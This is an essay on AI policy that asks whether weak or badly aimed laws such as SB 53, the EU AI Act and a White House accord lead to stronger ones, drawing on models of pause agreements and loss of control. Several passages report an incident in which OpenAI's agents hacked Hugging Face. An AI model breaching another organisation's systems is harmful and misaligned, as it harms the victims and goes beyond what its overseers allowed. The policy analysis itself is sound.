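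Gan allows for the possibility that a country would cheat on such an agreement. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if it keeps the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if it cheats and is caught. A chance of about 32 per cent of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating to about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1). But inspectors have to catch the cheat before it overtakes the other country, and they have less time to do so as compute grows. A cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. With Gan's illustrative costs, inspections fast enough to deter cheating become too expensive after about 19 months.

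An untargeted limit could help keep the time available to inspectors from shrinking. In the model, that time shrinks only because both countries keep adding compute. If both also stopped adding chips, it would stay the same unless researchers found better algorithms.

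## Does a weak or badly aimed law help or hinder a better one?

Suppose a weak law would remove 5 per cent of the danger from AI, and a stronger one would remove 50 per cent. If legislators have a 30 per cent chance of passing the stronger law in the next few years, it removes 15 per cent on average. Passing the weak law first raises the average to 18.5 per cent if that chance stays the same. If the weak law raises the chance to 40 per cent, the average is 23 per cent, but if it lowers the chance to 20 per cent, the average is 14 per cent, less than with no weak law at all. These invented figures show how a law's effect on later laws can outweigh its own effect on safety.

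A weak or badly aimed law can help lead to a better one. It can fund officials who learn how frontier companies work, require those companies to report what goes wrong, and create legal powers that a later legislature can extend with a short amendment. It can also hinder a better law, because the public may think somebody has dealt with the problem or because the first law itself forbids stricter rules. Carlsmith adds that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash or polarise people without making anyone safer.

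### California after the veto

In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models, and the firms that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

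Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide, as DeepSeek-V3 showed three months later. But that is a reason to cover more models, and his veto left even the large ones uncovered. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the alternative of regulating how people use AI, arguing that once a company has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an expert working group that helped lay the groundwork for SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as SB 1047, so his warning about false security applies to it too. SB 53 is also weaker, since SB 1047 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology industry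 lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

SB 53 includes ways to improve the law. Companies and the public can report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, whistleblowers are protected, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

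SB 53 faced its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law didn't cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, called that a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. This is what one would expect if SB 53 made a stronger law easier to pass, since legislators had a text to amend and the attack had exposed a specific gap in it.

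However, the state has also acted without relying on that text. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which the state could have brought without SB 53. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems and carries out another of the working group's main recommendations. But the scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

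SB 53 may also be part of the reason New York dropped the deployment ban from its RAISE Act, since opponents could point to SB 53 and ask why New York needed more. But without SB 53 as a model, Governor Hochul might have vetoed the whole bill, as Newsom had done. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so if California starts weakly, other governments could copy that too.

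### Europe's postponed duties

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act was badly aimed for reducing frontier risk. It concentrated on uses such as hiring and credit, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, and they added rules for such models to a bill that was already far along. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, but they also had reasons to want the rest of the Act. A separate frontier bill might have given them less reason to compromise.

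The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Companies complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026.

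This is evidence against the fear that an unpopular broad law will weaken a targeted one. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules, but they got one only for the high-risk duties. However, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and an agency can hold powers for years without using them. The long argument over the high-risk duties may also have taken time that officials could have spent on frontier models.

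### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, a weak federal law could block better state laws by overriding them, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" stops them from going further. Congress and the Trump administration have tried several versions of preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) cover most of them.

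| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | A ten-year freeze | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | A federal task force to challenge them in court, and a loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with federal regulation | A proposal |
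| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | A sponsor is rewriting it as a floor |

Colorado is the clearest example of a backlash. Its 2024 AI Act covered decisions about jobs and loans, not frontier research. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter law that mostly requires notices to the public. Supporters of frontier rules might conclude that they should avoid such laws.

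But a better-aimed bill still failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection at frontier developers. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The administration seems to have objected to state regulation itself, regardless of the danger it addressed.

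How long a federal law blocks state laws matters because AI can advance quickly. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, companies would have 64 times as much after three years.

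### The White House accord

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government discussed the rules with large companies but kept them private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked for the framework to be published so that Congress could use it in writing a law. For any early scheme to be a stepping stone to a better law, legislators have to be able to see it, because otherwise they can't learn from it.

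On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

- controls during training and deployment, including controls to stop models from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to make the company fix what the auditors find

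On paper, the first layer covers the kind of attack that SB 53 missed. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding". He has repeatedly preferred "self-policing" to broad legislation, so the accord partly serves as a substitute for a law. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

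The accord could still help a later law, because a company that already pays an auditor has less reason to oppose a law requiring one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. To do that well, a legislator would need to know what the auditors had found and whether the companies had chosen lenient ones.

So far the accord hasn't stopped Congress from considering stronger rules. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan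 hadn't released the full text by the end of November. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Keeping the option to stop

If a government acts too late, there may be no law that works. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could make governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He starts from a plan that would ban training above a compute threshold, gather most AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. He describes 15 ways the plan could become harder or fail. Five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult, and four are reversible.

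The plan depends on controlling training, because controlling a finished model is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful of chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone with access can copy them, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

Better algorithms also gradually undermine the plan. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If the trend continued, a single chip could train it in the same time after about ten years at the slower rate, or less than three at the faster one.

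Barnett doesn't compare types of slowdown. The last column of the next table applies his reasoning to a limit on new data centres.

| How governments could lose the option | Can they reverse it? | Effect of a data-centre limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty | Helps if fewer chips exist, harms if they go to many small sites or abroad |
| Companies learn to train across many small sites | With difficulty | May make it worse, because power is scarce at any one site |
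| Better algorithms make small clusters dangerous | Almost impossible | Slows this only partly |
| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Postpones it |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Postpones it |
| Countries refuse inspections | Yes | Leaves more time for diplomacy, if anyone uses it |

A general slowdown therefore keeps several options open for longer, but does little to prepare a government to use them. Barnett mostly recommends preparation. Governments would keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to tell training from other work, and track chips, preferably with devices that report their location. They would also require companies to report capabilities and incidents. Most of these measures would barely slow anybody. SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower rules fit the recommendation on company reporting,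 so a law that does little about today's danger could still help a government decide when to stop.

Some of this preparation has support in Congress. Members of both parties want to add chip controls to the year-end defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where exported chips are. According to Lau and colleagues, the American government had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. Shipments that large would be hard to undo.

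Barnett says that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early. His argument would have supported acting at almost any date, which weakens it. It is much more persuasive for cheap measures, such as a chip register, than for a halt that costs a great deal every year. He also gives no probabilities for his 15 pathways. The pathways matter most to someone who thinks governments may one day need a long, worldwide stop.

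### Do large companies want rules that keep rivals out?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that protect them like a "moat". The worry is reasonable because compliance costs burden small firms most, and a company that helps write the first law can shape the laws that copy it.

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to burden many start-ups. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which costs very roughly $100 million at ordinary rental prices for chips, and few start-ups come close to that scale. A rich new challenger would be covered, but it could probably afford the audits as well.

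Large companies have also put a lot of effort into opposing such rules. Silicon Valley's lobbyists made SB 1047 their main target, and OpenAI came to support a tougher SB 53 only after its own agents had embarrassed it. The technology trade group CCIA wants a single national standard. Its economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. This suggests that many companies see state regulation mainly as a burden.

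Amodei answers the charge by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The legislation he asks for in the November essay that Zvi reviews is a better answer. It would let states go further, and companies that complied could still be sued over harm. A company that only wanted protection from its rivals would have little reason to ask for either. But an essay is easy to write, and Bullock's complaint was about what Anthropic's lobbyists had supported in Congress, so the bills they back in 2027 will be better evidence.

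Self-interest is a bigger problem when a company supports a weak law that blocks a stronger one, because the company can benefit without excluding competitors. A company's position on whether a law should allow stronger ones (a floor) or block them (a ceiling) may therefore be better evidence of its motives than its general statements for or against regulation.

### What can three sequences show?

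Demand for more regulation doesn't seem to have fallen after the first AI laws, as it should have if those laws had given people false assurance or used up political support. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, yet more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question combined AI with data centres, and some of those voters may care much more about their power bills than about catastrophe. Concern might also have been even higher without the earlier laws.

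Outside events make it hard to isolate what any law did. ChatGPT changed the AI Act, the Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53, and an election changed the prospects of the FRONTIER Act. The three sequences also influenced one another, and none can be compared with a similar place that passed no law. They can therefore show that a weak law sometimes leads to a better one or gets in its way, but not how often either happens.

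None of the laws was a general slowdown, either. A halt on data centres, for example, would give a government staff who understand power grids and noise, and records of who applied for electricity. Those would help it find large clusters of chips, but it would learn almost nothing from them about what the models can do.

A small comparison between California and Utah may be possible in 2027. California can amend a law that already has an office, a reporting system and a yearly review, while Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah and will have to start again. If California closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed well before Utah passes anything, that will be modest evidence for the stepping-stone view, though California's politics would explain part of the difference.
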